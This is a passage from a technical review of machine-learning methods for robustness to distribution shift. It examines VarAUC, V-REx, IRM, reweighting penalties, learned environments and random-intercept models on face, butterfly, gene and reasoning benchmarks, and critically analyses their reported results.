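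The table gives the mean AUC before and after the shift, and the standard deviation across repetitions for the post-shift scores. The p-values are for the improvement over ERM, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Method | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | p | ETHEC, before | ETHEC, after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.826 | 0.666 ± 0.001 | – | 0.869 | 0.786 ± 0.030 | – |
| Sampling with IRM | 0.843 | 0.659 ± 0.087 | 0.6117 | 0.879 | 0.795 ± 0.034 | 0.1290 |
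| Sampling with CLOvE | 0.853 | 0.677 ± 0.012 | 0.0119 | 0.888 | 0.800 ± 0.040 | 0.0383 |
| Sampling with V-REx | 0.834 | 0.676 ± 0.004 | < 0.0001 | 0.877 | 0.805 ± 0.033 | 0.0383 |
| Sampling with VarAUC | 0.836 | 0.697 ± 0.027 | 0.0058 | 0.872 | 0.838 ± 0.049 | 0.0383 |

VarAUC had the highest AUC after the shift on both datasets. CLOvE and V-REx also beat ERM on both, but by less. IRM did not differ significantly from ERM. The tests compare each method only with ERM, so they do not establish that VarAUC is better than the other penalties.

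V-REx's gain of 0.019 on ETHEC is smaller than the standard deviation of either method, but it can still be statistically significant because the tests are paired. In each repetition, all methods started from the same weights and used the same data split, so a difficult split could lower all the scores without changing the differences between them.

The paper reports five repetitions in one place and ten in another, but its p-values suggest ten. With the listed spreads, V-REx's gain of 0.010 on CelebA would have a p-value of about 0.0025 after five repetitions and about 0.00001 after ten, and only the second is compatible with the reported value.

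Sampling without a penalty also beat ERM on CelebA (adjusted p = 0.0154), but not on ETHEC (adjusted p = 0.7677). It made no difference in the simulation, possibly because the simulated classes, unlike the celebrities, were equal in size. Part of each penalty's gain on CelebA may come from the sampling rather than the balancing.

### How much of the loss VarAUC recovers

On CelebA, ERM's AUC fell by 0.160 when the population changed, and VarAUC recovered 0.031 of that loss, or about 20%. On ETHEC, ERM's AUC fell by 0.083, and VarAUC recovered 0.052, or about 60%. V-REx recovered 6% of the loss on CelebA and 23% on ETHEC.

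The minority's share of the training data may explain some of the difference between the datasets. With 5% blond people and 150 subsets of two, about 31% of training steps contain a subset with two blond people. With 10% Nymphalidae and 200 subsets, about 87% of steps contain a subset with two Nymphalidae species.

In these fractions, ERM's score on the original population stands for the best score a method could reach on the new one. That is correct in the Gaussian model, but on CelebA the reachable score is probably lower. Most of the blond people in CelebA are women, so the shift in hair colour also changes the ratio of women to men. If half of the non-blond people and 90% of the blond people are women, the share of different-person pairs that combine a man and a woman falls from about 50% before the shift to 21% after it. These mixed pairs are presumably among the easiest to separate.

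Women may also be harder for current systems to tell apart. Ma, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Feature Regularization for Fair Face Recognition*, tested a strong face recogniser on CelebA at a threshold that passed one in 10,000 different-person pairs. It accepted 97.1% of same-person pairs for men and 93.9% for women. If no representation could reach 0.826 on a mostly blond population, VarAUC recovered more than a fifth of the avoidable loss.

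The error could go the other way on ETHEC. If Nymphalidae species are easier to tell apart than Lycaenidae species, the reachable score is above 0.869 and three fifths is too high. Even on the original population, ERM's score is not an upper limit, since CLOvE exceeded it on both datasets. A network trained mostly on the group that is common at test would be a better reference, but Slavutsky and Benjamini do not report one.

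All four penalties scored higher than ERM even before the shift, which complicates the claim that they make models more robust to it. CLOvE gained 0.027 on CelebA before the shift and only 0.011 after it, so it lost more from the shift than ERM did. V-REx gained almost the same amount before and after. Both seem to have trained a somewhat better face network in general. Only VarAUC gained much more after the shift than before it on both datasets, with 0.031 against 0.010 on CelebA and 0.052 against 0.003 on ETHEC.

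### Tuning against a made-up attribute

Slavutsky and Benjamini tuned λ as in the simulation, against a made-up attribute that marks the top 10% of examples on the first principal component. They did not use hair colour or butterfly family, because choosing λ by performance on mostly blond people, for example, would have revealed the attribute.

This avoids ordinary validation's bias towards a small λ, but it assumes that a λ suited to one shift also suits another. The first principal component of photographs often reflects overall brightness, so two photographs of the same person can fall on different sides of the cut. In Slavutsky and Benjamini's model, however, the attributes belong to the person. The search also used only one repetition of each experiment, so chance could have affected the result.

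The chosen values for VarAUC were fairly stable, at 1.5 in the simulation and 0.2 on both real datasets. V-REx's ranged from 3 in the simulation to 0.1 on ETHEC and 0.01 on CelebA. Because the implementation penalises the standard deviation s of the losses, the gradient gives each subset the weight

1 + λ(ℓₑ − ℓ̄)/s

where ℓₑ is the subset's loss and ℓ̄ is the average over subsets. A subset one standard deviation harder than average therefore had a weight of 4 in the simulation, 1.1 on ETHEC and 1.01 on CelebA. A change of 1% is so small that V-REx on CelebA was almost the same method as sampling alone. Its p-value, the lowest in the table, is therefore weak evidence for balancing losses.

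### Which pairs improved

To find out where the gains came from, Slavutsky and Benjamini calculated each training pair's contrastive loss under the ERM network and subtracted its loss under the VarAUC network. They did this separately for same-class and different-class pairs, and for the majority and the minority.

On both datasets, most pairs from different minority classes had a higher loss under ERM. Differences in the other three groups were smaller, and ERM did better on same-class pairs. This agrees with the Gaussian model, where ERM also did worst on pairs of minority classes.

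VarAUC could produce much the same pattern simply by pushing all images farther apart. Losses would then rise for same-class pairs and fall for different-class pairs, with a smaller fall in the majority if most of its different-class pairs were already beyond the margin. The AUC after the shift is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because multiplying every distance by the same number would not change the AUC. The loss analysis also covers only training classes, so it cannot show that new minority pairs improved for the same reason.

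### What the two tests leave open

Each test shifted one attribute with two values, and both shifts were extreme. On ETHEC, the minority in training contained at most 56 species, because the six families together have only 561. The result depends on which species these were.

The networks were also small. An AUC of 0.826 on familiar kinds of people is far below what current face recognition achieves, as the acceptance rates above suggest. A stronger network trained on millions of photographs might already tell blond people apart well, leaving less for a penalty to correct, as happened with pretrained models on the DomainBed datasets.

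No one appears to have independently replicated either experiment. The Hebrew University's page for the paper by Slavutsky and Benjamini lists three citations in Scopus. The best evidence on whether the idea works at a larger scale comes from two earlier projects that used invariance for similar problems but built their environments differently.

### Rare attributes within a class

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, address datasets in which a few classes have most of the images. The usual remedies give rare classes more weight, but Tang and colleagues point out that attributes are unevenly distributed within each class too. If most of the doves photographed are white, a classifier will be less confident about a brown dove, however many dove photographs the dataset contains.

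They assume that low confidence in the correct label indicates a rare attribute. After 60 rounds of ordinary training, they build two environments. One samples each class's images uniformly. The other samples low-confidence images more often, so that the 20% of a class's images with the lowest confidence make up 80% of the samples from that class. They rebuild the environments every 20 rounds.

The penalty is the distance between each image's features and the average features of its class across both environments. It is a version of the centre loss, which makes the features of a class more compact. The objective adds up the same two terms over all the images in both environments and never compares one environment with the other, although Tang and colleagues describe the penalty as a form of IRM. If the environments are the same size, this amounts to training on one dataset in which low-confidence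 images make up 50% of each class instead of 20%. The method is therefore closer to reweighting than to V-REx or VarAUC.

Their main benchmark, ImageNet-GLT, has about 113,000 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 4 and 570 images per class. ImageNet has no attribute labels, so they used a pretrained network to group the images of each class into six clusters and treated the clusters as attributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the mix of classes, the mix of attributes or both become balanced at test.

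| Penalty | Environments | Class mix changes | Attribute mix changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 1 | 42.52 | 41.73 | 34.75 |
| Centre loss | 1 | 39.74 | 39.99 | 32.82 |
| IRM | 2 | 43.70 | 44.47 | 36.03 |
| Centre loss | 2 | 45.97 | 45.89 | 37.96 |
| Centre loss | 3 | 46.06 | 45.95 | 38.32 |

With a single environment, the centre loss hurt performance. Tang and colleagues explain that the average features of a class reflect its common attributes, so if 90% of bananas are yellow, pulling every banana's features towards the average strengthens the link between bananas and yellow. With two environments, the centre loss improved on ERM by 3 to 4 points, and a third environment added little. IRM also helped, but its loss became NaN during training in two of five runs.

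When only the attribute mix changed, the centre loss improved accuracy on both common and rare attributes. It rose from 56.95% to 61.38% on the most common clusters and from 28.12% to 31.49% on the rarest, so the gap between them grew by about one point. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique, did as well as the centre loss, with 46.29% overall. Using both gave 52.14%, so the two methods seem to correct different errors. Two popular methods for rebalancing classes scored 41.59% and 41.70%, no better than ERM, as expected when the class mix does not change.

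On a second benchmark, with 29 classes of objects in everyday scenes, the method raised accuracy from 63.79% to 65.31% when both mixes changed. All these tests use the same classes as training, and the attributes vary between images of one class. The results therefore support inferring environments from a model's confidence, as in the work on Waterbirds, but are not evidence of transfer to new classes.

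### Splitting people into groups

Ma and colleagues worked on a problem closer to class-level shift. They trained face recognisers on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 celebrities, most of them white and male, and tested the recognisers on new people. They divided the training data by person, because race and sex are attributes of the person rather than of a single photograph.

Their method does not use demographic labels. It works as follows:

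1. Train the network in the ordinary way for one pass through the data.
2. Freeze the network and split the people into two groups, choosing the split that makes the V-REx objective as large as possible.
3. Add this split to those found earlier, and train the network with the IRMv1 penalty on all of them.
4. Return to step 2, until there are three splits.

Step 2 resembles EIIL's search for a partition. A deliberate split into two large groups should reveal a shared trait more clearly than Slavutsky and Benjamini's random subsets of two people. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the first split separated men from women. The second grouped white and South Asian men together, and the third may reflect hair texture.

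The main test, MFR, contains 1.6 million photographs of 242,000 non-celebrities. The score is the percentage of same-person pairs that the system accepts at a fixed rate of false matches. The baseline, ArcFace, is a standard training loss that forces different people's features apart by a fixed angle. These results use a ResNet-50 network.

| Training | African | Caucasian | South Asian | East Asian | Average |
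|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 74.54 | 84.43 | 81.47 | 53.27 | 73.43 |
| With splits by race and sex | 76.55 | 85.18 | 83.00 | 54.61 | 74.84 |
| With learned splits | 77.00 | 85.30 | 82.88 | 54.93 | 75.03 |

The improvement over ArcFace is reliable. Over five runs, the average was 75.07 with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 73.19 and 0.18 for ArcFace. With a larger network, ResNet-100, the average rose from 76.90 to 79.44. The gain was smaller, from 80.32 to 81.17, when the method was added to CIFP, a stronger baseline that already gives more weight to faces it tends to confuse.

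Learned splits scored 0.19 points higher than splits by race and sex, which is too small a difference to show that they are better. The race and sex labels also came from pretrained classifiers, so some of them are wrong. Still, this is a rare case in which inferred environments matched labelled ones on a large problem with new classes.

The method improved face recognition across groups but only slightly narrowed the gaps between them. The gap between Caucasian and East Asian faces shrank from 31.2 to 30.4 points. On CelebA, at a false match rate of one in 100,000, acceptance rose from 90.86% to 91.66% for women and from 96.35% to 96.61% for men, which narrowed the gap from 5.49 to 4.95 points.

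Varying the number of splits also raises doubts about the mechanism. On top of CIFP with ResNet-50, one split raised the average from 75.57 to 76.75, and three raised it to 77.19. Most of the gain came from the first split, which separated the sexes, although the score averages over races. With that split alone, the standard deviation between races rose from 11.86 to 12.20, and only with three did it fall to 11.49. The penalty may act partly as general regularisation, which would fit the higher scores before the shift in Slavutsky and Benjamini's experiments. Lin and colleagues' impossibility result also applies here, since the splits come only from photographs and identities. The search treats whatever the network handles unevenly as spurious, but some groups could be harder to recognise.

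Ma and colleagues want to keep the network from depending too much on cues such as hairstyle, which identifies a person in training only if that person's few photographs all show the same one. They leave race and sex in the features because both help to tell people apart. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) measured how much group information remains after training with IRM and V-REx penalties across demographic groups. Its method did best on several measures of fairness, but a linear classifier could identify a person's group more easily from its features than from those of a competing method. The paper attributes this to the IRM penalty, which acts only on the detector's final output, so the features can still encode the group. A detector uses only that output, but a verification system compares the features themselves, so a penalty for verification has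 to act on the distances between them, as VarAUC does.

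## Building environments from a single dataset

Hierarchical sampling needs classes to sample, and methods such as EIIL need a model whose mistakes reveal groups. Four recent methods instead create environments by drawing small samples, reweighting examples, transforming inputs or rewriting them. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled inputs and labels cannot determine which features are invariant, so each method has to add an assumption about the data or the shift.

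### Small samples that happen to be unusual

Slavutsky and Blei apply the idea behind class subsets to individual examples. They want a model's predictions to be more uncertain for inputs where the training data are a poor guide. Their Bayesian method, variational inference under distribution shifts (VIDS), uses a probability distribution over the weights of a network's last layer instead of a single set of weights.

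In an ordinary Bayesian network this distribution depends only on the training data, but in VIDS it also depends on the new input. Suppose a feature equals 0.5 in every training example. An intercept of 1 with a weight of 0 on this feature gives the same predictions as an intercept of 0 with a weight of 2. For a new input where the feature equals 3, the first pair contributes 1 and the second contributes 6. We can therefore tell from the new input, even without its label, that the training data don't determine the prediction.

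VIDS uses a second network to produce the weight distribution for each new input. Training that network requires inputs from a shifted population, which are usually unavailable, so VIDS imitates them:

1. Draw several pairs of datasets from the training data, with replacement. Each pair has a synthetic training set and a small synthetic test set.
2. For each pair, compute the weight distributions for the synthetic test inputs. Score them by how well they explain the synthetic training labels, minus a term for their distance from the prior.
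3. Add up the scores and penalise their variance across pairs, as in V-REx.
4. Update the second network and draw new pairs.

The printed objective adds the variance to a score that training maximises. This would reward differences between pairs, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

The synthetic training sets were roughly as large as the original data, so they varied little. Only the synthetic test sets, which had 20 to 50 examples, could vary enough to imitate a shift. Unlike an ordinary bootstrap, which relies on samples that resemble the full dataset, VIDS relies on the rare samples that differ from it.

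Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with three methods that raise uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. In a regression simulation, the training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. VIDS had a root-mean-square error of 0.068, compared with 0.081 for the best alternative. In a classification simulation without training inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, VIDS tied with one alternative at 90.0% accuracy and had a lower calibration error (0.011 compared with 0.018). VIDS was the most accurate method in six image tests. Three of these used CelebA, with 500 training images and an attribute, such as heavy makeup, whose share fell from 90% to 10%.

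These gains probably do not come from samples that imitate the shift. In both simulations, many test inputs lie in a range that the training data leave out, so no subsample can contain them. On CelebA a subsample could match the new mix, but each run drew only 500 test sets of 20 images, ten at each of 50 steps. The chance that 20 random images include at least ten from a 10% minority is about 1 in 140,000, so almost no run would have contained such a set. The variance penalty also had a coefficient of only 0.001, and no experiment removed it. The whole improvement could come from letting the weights depend on the new input.

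Subsampling a dataset can change only how often the kinds of example already in it occur. It therefore doesn't need environment labels, but it requires the assumption that the new population contains no new kinds of example.

### Reweighting by the prediction

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, construct the environments deliberately instead of relying on chance. Their method is for regression with squared error, and it starts from an assumption about how the outcome arises:

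Y = g₀(X) + ε

Here g₀ is the causal predictor, a function of the direct causes of Y. The noise ε has mean zero and variance σ², and is independent of g₀(X). The inputs X may include effects of Y, as long as g₀ does not depend on them.

The causal predictor's error, Y − g₀(X), is ε. Since ε is independent of g₀(X), the average squared error is σ² whether g₀(X) is low or high. Predictors that use effects of Y often lack this property, so it is possible to look for the causal predictor in a single dataset.

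For any candidate predictor g, we can use this property to create an environment by reweighting the examples according to g(X) alone, for instance by doubling the weight of every example with a high prediction. This changes how often each prediction occurs, but not the distribution of Y for a given prediction. The loss in the new environment is therefore a weighted average of the mean squared errors at each predicted value. It is the same under every such reweighting exactly when the mean squared error is the same at every predicted value.

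Like V-REx, the method looks for equal losses across environments. V-REx can reject the causal predictor when the noise in Y differs between observed environments. Reweighting a single dataset by g₀(X) cannot cause this problem as long as the noise is independent of g₀(X). But if expensive houses are harder to price than cheap ones, the causal predictor's squared error rises with its prediction, so the method penalises that predictor. The regression simulation for VIDS has noise of this kind.

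### A worked example

One of the simulations in Yang and colleagues has the same structure as the linear example in the opening section, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = 2X₁ + ε₁  and  X₂ = 0.5Y + ε₂

X₁ has a standard normal distribution. The noise ε₁ is always close to +2 or −2, and ε₂ is close to +1.5 or −1.5. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, treat these values as exact.

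The causal predictor, 2X₁, has a squared error of 4 on every example. Least squares gives 1.38X₁ + 0.62X₂, with a mean squared error of 2.77. Its error is 0.46 in size when the two noise terms have the same sign and 2.31 when they have opposite signs. Noise terms with the same sign also move the prediction 1.54 away from 2X₁, compared with 0.31 for opposite signs. Extreme predictions therefore come more often from the accurate cases, and the squared error depends on which predictions an environment contains:

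| Environment | Least squares | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 2.77 | 4 |
| Predictions between −1 and 1 | 3.10 | 4 |
| Predictions below −2 | 2.36 | 4 |
| Predictions below −4 | 1.75 | 4 |

Each column uses that predictor's own predictions to form the environments.

Checking every possible reweighting would be impractical, but Yang and colleagues prove that simple cut-offs are enough. For a cut-off s, with L(g) as the mean squared error over all examples, let

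D(s) = E[(Y − g(X))² · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − L(g) · P(g(X) ≤ s)

The first term adds up the squared error of the examples with predictions up to s. The second is what that sum would be if the squared error were constant. The penalty T(g) is the average of D(s)² over the distribution of the model's predictions. This is a Cramér–von Mises criterion, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, in this case the distribution of predictions and the same distribution weighted by squared error. Training minimises L(g) + λT(g).

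In the example, 19% of the least-squares predictions are below −2. Their average squared error is 0.41 lower than the overall average, so D(−2) is about −0.08. Averaging D(s)² over all cut-offs gives a penalty of about 0.0033. The causal predictor has zero penalty but a loss of 4, so it has a lower objective than least squares only when λ exceeds about 370.

### What the worst-case guarantee covers

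For any λ above zero, the penalised loss equals a worst-case loss:

L(g) + λT(g) = max over h of { loss after reweighting by h − (1/4λ) ∫ h′(u)² du }

An example's weight is 1 + h(u) minus the average of h, where u is the rank of the example's prediction, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The integral penalises weights that change sharply with rank. A larger λ lowers this penalty, so the worst case includes stronger reweighting.

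Some of the weights may be negative, and then the result is not a probability distribution. For the least-squares predictor in the example, the worst case involves negative weights once λ exceeds about 35, far below the 370 at which the causal predictor starts to do better. If the weights must be non-negative, the penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst case, but it may be a loose one.

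The guarantee covers only changes in how often each prediction occurs, and these leave P(Y|X) unchanged. If X₂ starts to fall when Y rises, P(Y|X) changes, and the guarantee no longer applies. Protection against such a change depends on whether the penalty leads to the causal predictor.

### When the causal predictor is the only solution

Several predictors can have a constant squared error. Yang and colleagues therefore assume orthogonality, meaning that E[g(X)ε] = 0 for every predictor g with this property. The loss of such a predictor is then

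E[(Y − g(X))²] = σ² + E[(g(X) − g₀(X))²]

so the causal predictor has the lowest loss among them. As λ grows, the solution approaches it.

This condition replaces the environment labels that other methods use, and one dataset is not enough to test it. The condition can fail if a hidden variable influences both Y and one of the inputs. A predictor that uses this input may then have a constant squared error and a lower loss than the causal predictor.

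The method also fails when the inputs and the outcome are jointly normal and the least-squares predictor differs from the causal one. The least-squares errors are then independent of the inputs, so their mean square is constant and the penalty is zero. Least squares also has the lowest loss, so the method selects it at every λ. If both noise terms in the worked example were normal with the same variances, the least-squares coefficients would still be 1.38 and 0.62, but the mean squared error would be 2.77 at every level of prediction. In this example, X₂ can be identified as an effect of Y only from the shape of the noise, so the signal would be weak with nearly normal data.

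The penalty also provides a statistical test. The test statistic is the penalty's sample value multiplied by the number of examples n and divided by the variance of the squared errors. For the causal predictor, this statistic exceeds 0.461 in about 5% of large samples. For the least-squares predictor above, it would be about 1 with 2,000 examples, so the test would usually reject that predictor. A predictor can pass without being causal, because passing shows only that its squared error looks constant.

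### Simulations

Yang and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples from the linear model and then changed how X₂ depends on Y. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Test data | Least squares | Penalised, λ = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| X₂ = −0.5Y + ε₂ | 9.17 | 4.03 |
| X₂ = Y + 3ε₂ | 8.93 | 4.02 |
| X₂ = −Y + ε₂ | 13.86 | 4.01 |

The penalised model matches the causal predictor, whose error is about 4.01 throughout. In a variant of this simulation, a recorded variable also shifted X₂ slightly between environments. Two methods that rely on such observed differences, anchor regression and DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), had worst-case errors of 6.56 and 12.68. The reweighting penalty reached 4.22 without using the recorded variable. All methods in this comparison were tuned on the test error.

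A second, harder simulation used a curved relation between cause and outcome, inputs that each mixed the cause with an effect, and a small neural network as the model. The causal predictor has an error of about 1 on all the test data.

| λ | Distance from causal predictor | Error without shift | Worst error over three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 4.08 |
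| 500 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 3.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 2.64 |

The penalty more than halved the worst error but never brought it close to 1. At λ = 10,000 the network was farther from the causal predictor than ERM was. Yang and colleagues suggest that sampling error is one reason, because in a finite sample even the causal predictor has a small but nonzero penalty, so a large λ can favour a worse function whose penalty happens to be smaller.

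Their theory implies that the causal predictor's average penalty in a sample is roughly the variance of ε² divided by 6n. This is 0.00067 in the second simulation but 0.000013 in the linear one, where noise close to ±2 makes the squared error almost exactly 4 on every example. The linear simulation is therefore unusually favourable to the method. There is also no established rule for choosing λ from a single dataset.

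### Predicting gene activity

The main test on real data uses gene activity measured in single human cells. A linear model predicts the activity of one gene, EIF1, from that of nine others. The training data contain untreated cells and cells from up to ten experiments, each of which suppressed one of these ten genes. Each test environment contains cells in which a gene outside this set was suppressed, and the 50 used are those on which least squares, fitted to untreated cells, did worst. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst test environment.

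| Experiments in training | Least squares | DRIG | Reweighting penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

With untreated cells alone, the reweighting penalty cut the worst error by a third. DRIG needed three to five experiments to do as well. Further experiments barely helped the reweighting penalty, which works within each environment and ignores differences between them. DRIG does use those differences, and combining the two methods gave the lowest error in every row where both were available.

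These figures show what the method can achieve with the right λ, because Yang and colleagues chose every method's settings to minimise its worst test error. With untreated cells alone, the best λ was always 10⁵ or 10⁶, at the top of the range they searched, and someone with only those cells would have had no way to choose it.

### Learned transformations

Matymov and colleagues create environments by changing the inputs themselves. Their framework, universal adaptive environment discovery, starts with a family of transformations, such as rotating a digit by an angle γ or recolouring digits so that colour disagrees with the label at a rate γ. It then learns a distribution Π over γ together with the model:

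min over θ and Π: average loss + η · penalty + β · KL(Π‖Π₀)

The penalty can be that of IRM, V-REx or CORAL, computed over environments drawn from Π. There is also a version of group DRO. The last term measures how far Π has moved from a fixed starting distribution Π₀.

EIIL searches for the split that maximises its penalty, but this objective selects environments that make the loss and the penalty small. Without the last term, Π could converge on easy environments. An experiment on Coloured MNIST supports this reading. Removing the term lowered the average disagreement between colour and label from 0.35 to 0.20, and IRM's accuracy on the test environment from 72.3% to 67.5%.

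IRM scored 66.8% with the usual training environments, at 10% and 20% disagreement, and 72.2% with hand-chosen environments at 20% and 80%, so the learned distribution did as well as a good manual choice. On Rotated MNIST, the learned distribution raised accuracy at the worst angle from 65.8% to 94.2%. This comparison is uneven, because ordinary IRM trained on two angles while the learned distribution covered all five test angles.

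On Waterbirds, the adaptive version of group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8% with a ResNet-50, compared with a published 86.0% for ordinary group DRO. With a ResNet-18, both scored 78.0%. Matymov and colleagues describe the method as free of predefined groups, but they used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, and measuring that accuracy requires group labels.

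Learned transformations can imitate only the shifts included in the chosen family, so a family of rotations cannot prepare a model for a change in colour. Unlike subsampling and reweighting, they can produce conditions within that family that are absent from the original data, such as a new angle or a reversed link between colour and label. In place of the missing environment labels, they rely on the researcher's knowledge of what might change and which changes leave the correct label intact.

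### Rewritten problems for language models

A language model may solve an arithmetic problem about money but fail when the same arithmetic appears in a question about drug doses. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, treat the subject matter as the environment. They used a large model, GPT-4.5, to extract the logical structure of each problem and write four versions with that structure, in mathematics, medicine, law and science. GPT-4.5 also wrote step-by-step solutions, and they trained a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, on these.

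After GPT-4.5 also checked whether the versions shared the same logic, 39,000 sets of four problems remained, and 80% of them were used for training. Each set went entirely into either the training data or the test data. When the researchers split the versions individually instead, test scores rose by about ten points, because the model had already trained on the same logic in another subject.

The method changes the training update instead of adding a penalty to the loss. For each weight, it computes the gradient on all four versions and multiplies the average gradient by exp(−0.5V), where V is the variance of the four. If the gradients are all 1, the variance is zero and the update stays at 1. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the update shrinks to 0.14. Weights whose gradients vary more across subjects therefore change more slowly.

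The method averaged 77.0% over four reasoning benchmarks with shifted test questions, compared with 67.3% for V-REx, 66.7% for IRM and 63.8% for ordinary training. The next table gives accuracy on one of these benchmarks, the Advanced Reasoning Benchmark, including results with parts of the method removed.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, main comparison | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
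| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Full method | 79.4% |
| Four subjects, plain average of gradients | 75.1% |
| Full method, but with unrelated problems grouped together | 73.6% |
| One subject only | 65.8% |

The first and fifth rows appear to describe the same training on the same rewritten problems, yet they differ by ten points. If 65.1% is the right baseline, IRM and V-REx improved on ordinary training by about four points. If it is 75.1%, both made the model worse, and shrinking the updates added about four points instead of fourteen. The results of Cheng and colleagues therefore don't show whether balancing penalties help on rewritten problems. They do suggest that the groups need to share the same logic, since grouping unrelated problems gave a lower score than plain averaging over matched ones.

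Cheng and colleagues withheld the benchmark's own law and biology questions from training, but the rewritten problems covered both fields, so the subjects tested were not entirely new either.

Rewriting can imitate a change of subject or vocabulary while the reasoning stays the same, but it cannot add kinds of reasoning that the original problems lack, or subjects that nobody thought to request. It also works only if the large model preserves the logic when it changes the setting. A medical version that needs an extra fact about a drug is a different problem, and any disagreement between its gradients and the original's would partly reflect a real difference in what the model being trained has to learn.

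## Modelling the environment instead of balancing it

All the methods so far rely on some feature whose relation to the label stays the same. In two 2026 papers, Slavutsky, Blei and colleagues instead model how environments differ and then average over the differences. Slavutsky also co-wrote the work on class-level shift.

### When the environment changes the label

*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) uses the example of hospitals that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. If every hospital applies the same criteria, the state of the lungs determines the diagnosis and the marks of a particular scanner are spurious. But if one hospital diagnoses pneumonia in borderline cases that another dismisses, identical lungs can receive different labels. Knowing the hospital then helps to predict the label even when the state of the lungs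 is known, so in general no representation satisfies IRM's condition.

Their aim is to predict well on average in new hospitals from the same population as the training hospitals. The best predictor for this purpose is

p(y|x) = ∫ p(e|x) p(y|x, e) de

This averages the label probabilities of all hospitals, weighting each hospital by how likely it is to have produced the image x. The average includes hospitals outside the training set, so it requires a model of how hospitals vary. Slavutsky and Blei use a random-intercept model:

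E[y | x, γₑ] = η⁻¹(βᵀf(x) + γₑ), with γₑ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here f is a neural network, β is a set of weights, and η⁻¹ turns the score into a prediction. For yes-or-no labels, η⁻¹ can be the logistic function. Each environment has a single number, γₑ, that raises or lowers all its scores. Statisticians have used linear versions of this model since the 1960s, for example to study students grouped by school. *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2026) replaced the linear parts with neural networks.

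Suppose an X-ray has a score of 1. The probability of a pneumonia diagnosis is 73% at an average hospital, 88% at a lenient one with γₑ = 1, and 50% at a strict one with γₑ = −1. For a new hospital, averaging over all possible hospitals gives about 70% if σ is 1.

Training maximises the joint probability of each environment's labels, averaged over the possible values of γₑ. This average usually has no exact formula, so the method computes it by solving a differential equation numerically, in a way that lets gradients reach the network.

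For yes-or-no labels, averaging over γₑ moves the probability towards 50% but never past it. The predicted label therefore depends only on βᵀf(x), and any gain in accuracy has to come from a better f.

Slavutsky and Blei also show that minimising the average risk amounts to maximising the likelihood of labels in the pooled population. ERM with cross-entropy does the same, so the two have the same target when there are enough environments. The random-intercept model can help when there are few. If the images from a lenient hospital carry a scanner mark, ERM may learn to treat the mark as a sign of pneumonia, whereas the random-intercept model can attribute the extra diagnoses to γₑ.

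This explanation depends on the model's assumption that the inputs are independent of γₑ, which a scanner mark violates. If the network can identify the hospital from the mark, f(x) can include the hospital's leniency, and γₑ is no longer needed to account for it.

### Independence from the environment and lost information

Slavutsky and Blei compare their method with invariant learning by measuring information. Let I(y; x | f(x)) be the information about the label that the input contains but the representation loses. It satisfies

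I(y; x | f(x)) = I(y; e | f(x)) + I(y; x | e, f(x)) − I(y; e | x)

The first term on the right is the information the environment still gives about the label once the representation is known, and it is zero for an invariant representation. The second is the information lost within each environment, and the third does not depend on the representation. Making the representation more independent of the environment lowers the first term but can raise the second by more.

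Their version of Coloured MNIST is an example. Even digits have label 1 with probability 0.75 + r in one colour and 0.75 − r in the other. For odd digits the probabilities are 0.25 + r and 0.25 − r, and r is 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 in the three training environments. By a calculation that is not in the paper, a representation that records only whether the digit is even is almost independent of the environment. Adding colour recovers 0.10 bits of information within environments and increases the dependence on the environment by only 0.01 bits, so the representation with colour scores better under the formula.

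The answer changes if the population also contains environments with negative r. If positive and negative values are equally common, colour does not predict the label on average, so keeping it has no benefit.

The two aims can also coincide. If some invariant representation keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label, the smallest representation with the best average performance is invariant too.

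### Tests of the random-intercept model

In a simulation with 50 training environments, the outcome was y = c + αe + ε, where c was a cause that also varied with the environment e. The inputs were c and a noisy measurement s of αe. The random-intercept model came close to the lowest possible risk at every α, while ERM, V-REx and especially IRM did much worse as α grew.

The theory does not fully explain this result. Within one environment αe is constant, so s adds nothing, and with 1,000 examples per environment a random-intercept model should learn to use c alone. The best predictor also uses c and s to estimate e. With α and all the variances equal to 1, its risk is 0.14, compared with 0.35 for a predictor that uses c alone. Pooled regression on c and s estimates the best average prediction, so ERM should do well here. Part of the gap may come from how each method estimates the spread of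 the outcome, which also affects the risk.

On the Coloured MNIST variant, Slavutsky and Blei tested the networks with r set to 0.15, zero, and three negative values. The random-intercept model's accuracy was closest to the best possible in every test environment, ahead of ERM, IRM, V-REx and CLOvE. The same held in a version where colour has no effect on the label once the digit is known. Slavutsky and Blei conclude that the model retains useful information about colour.

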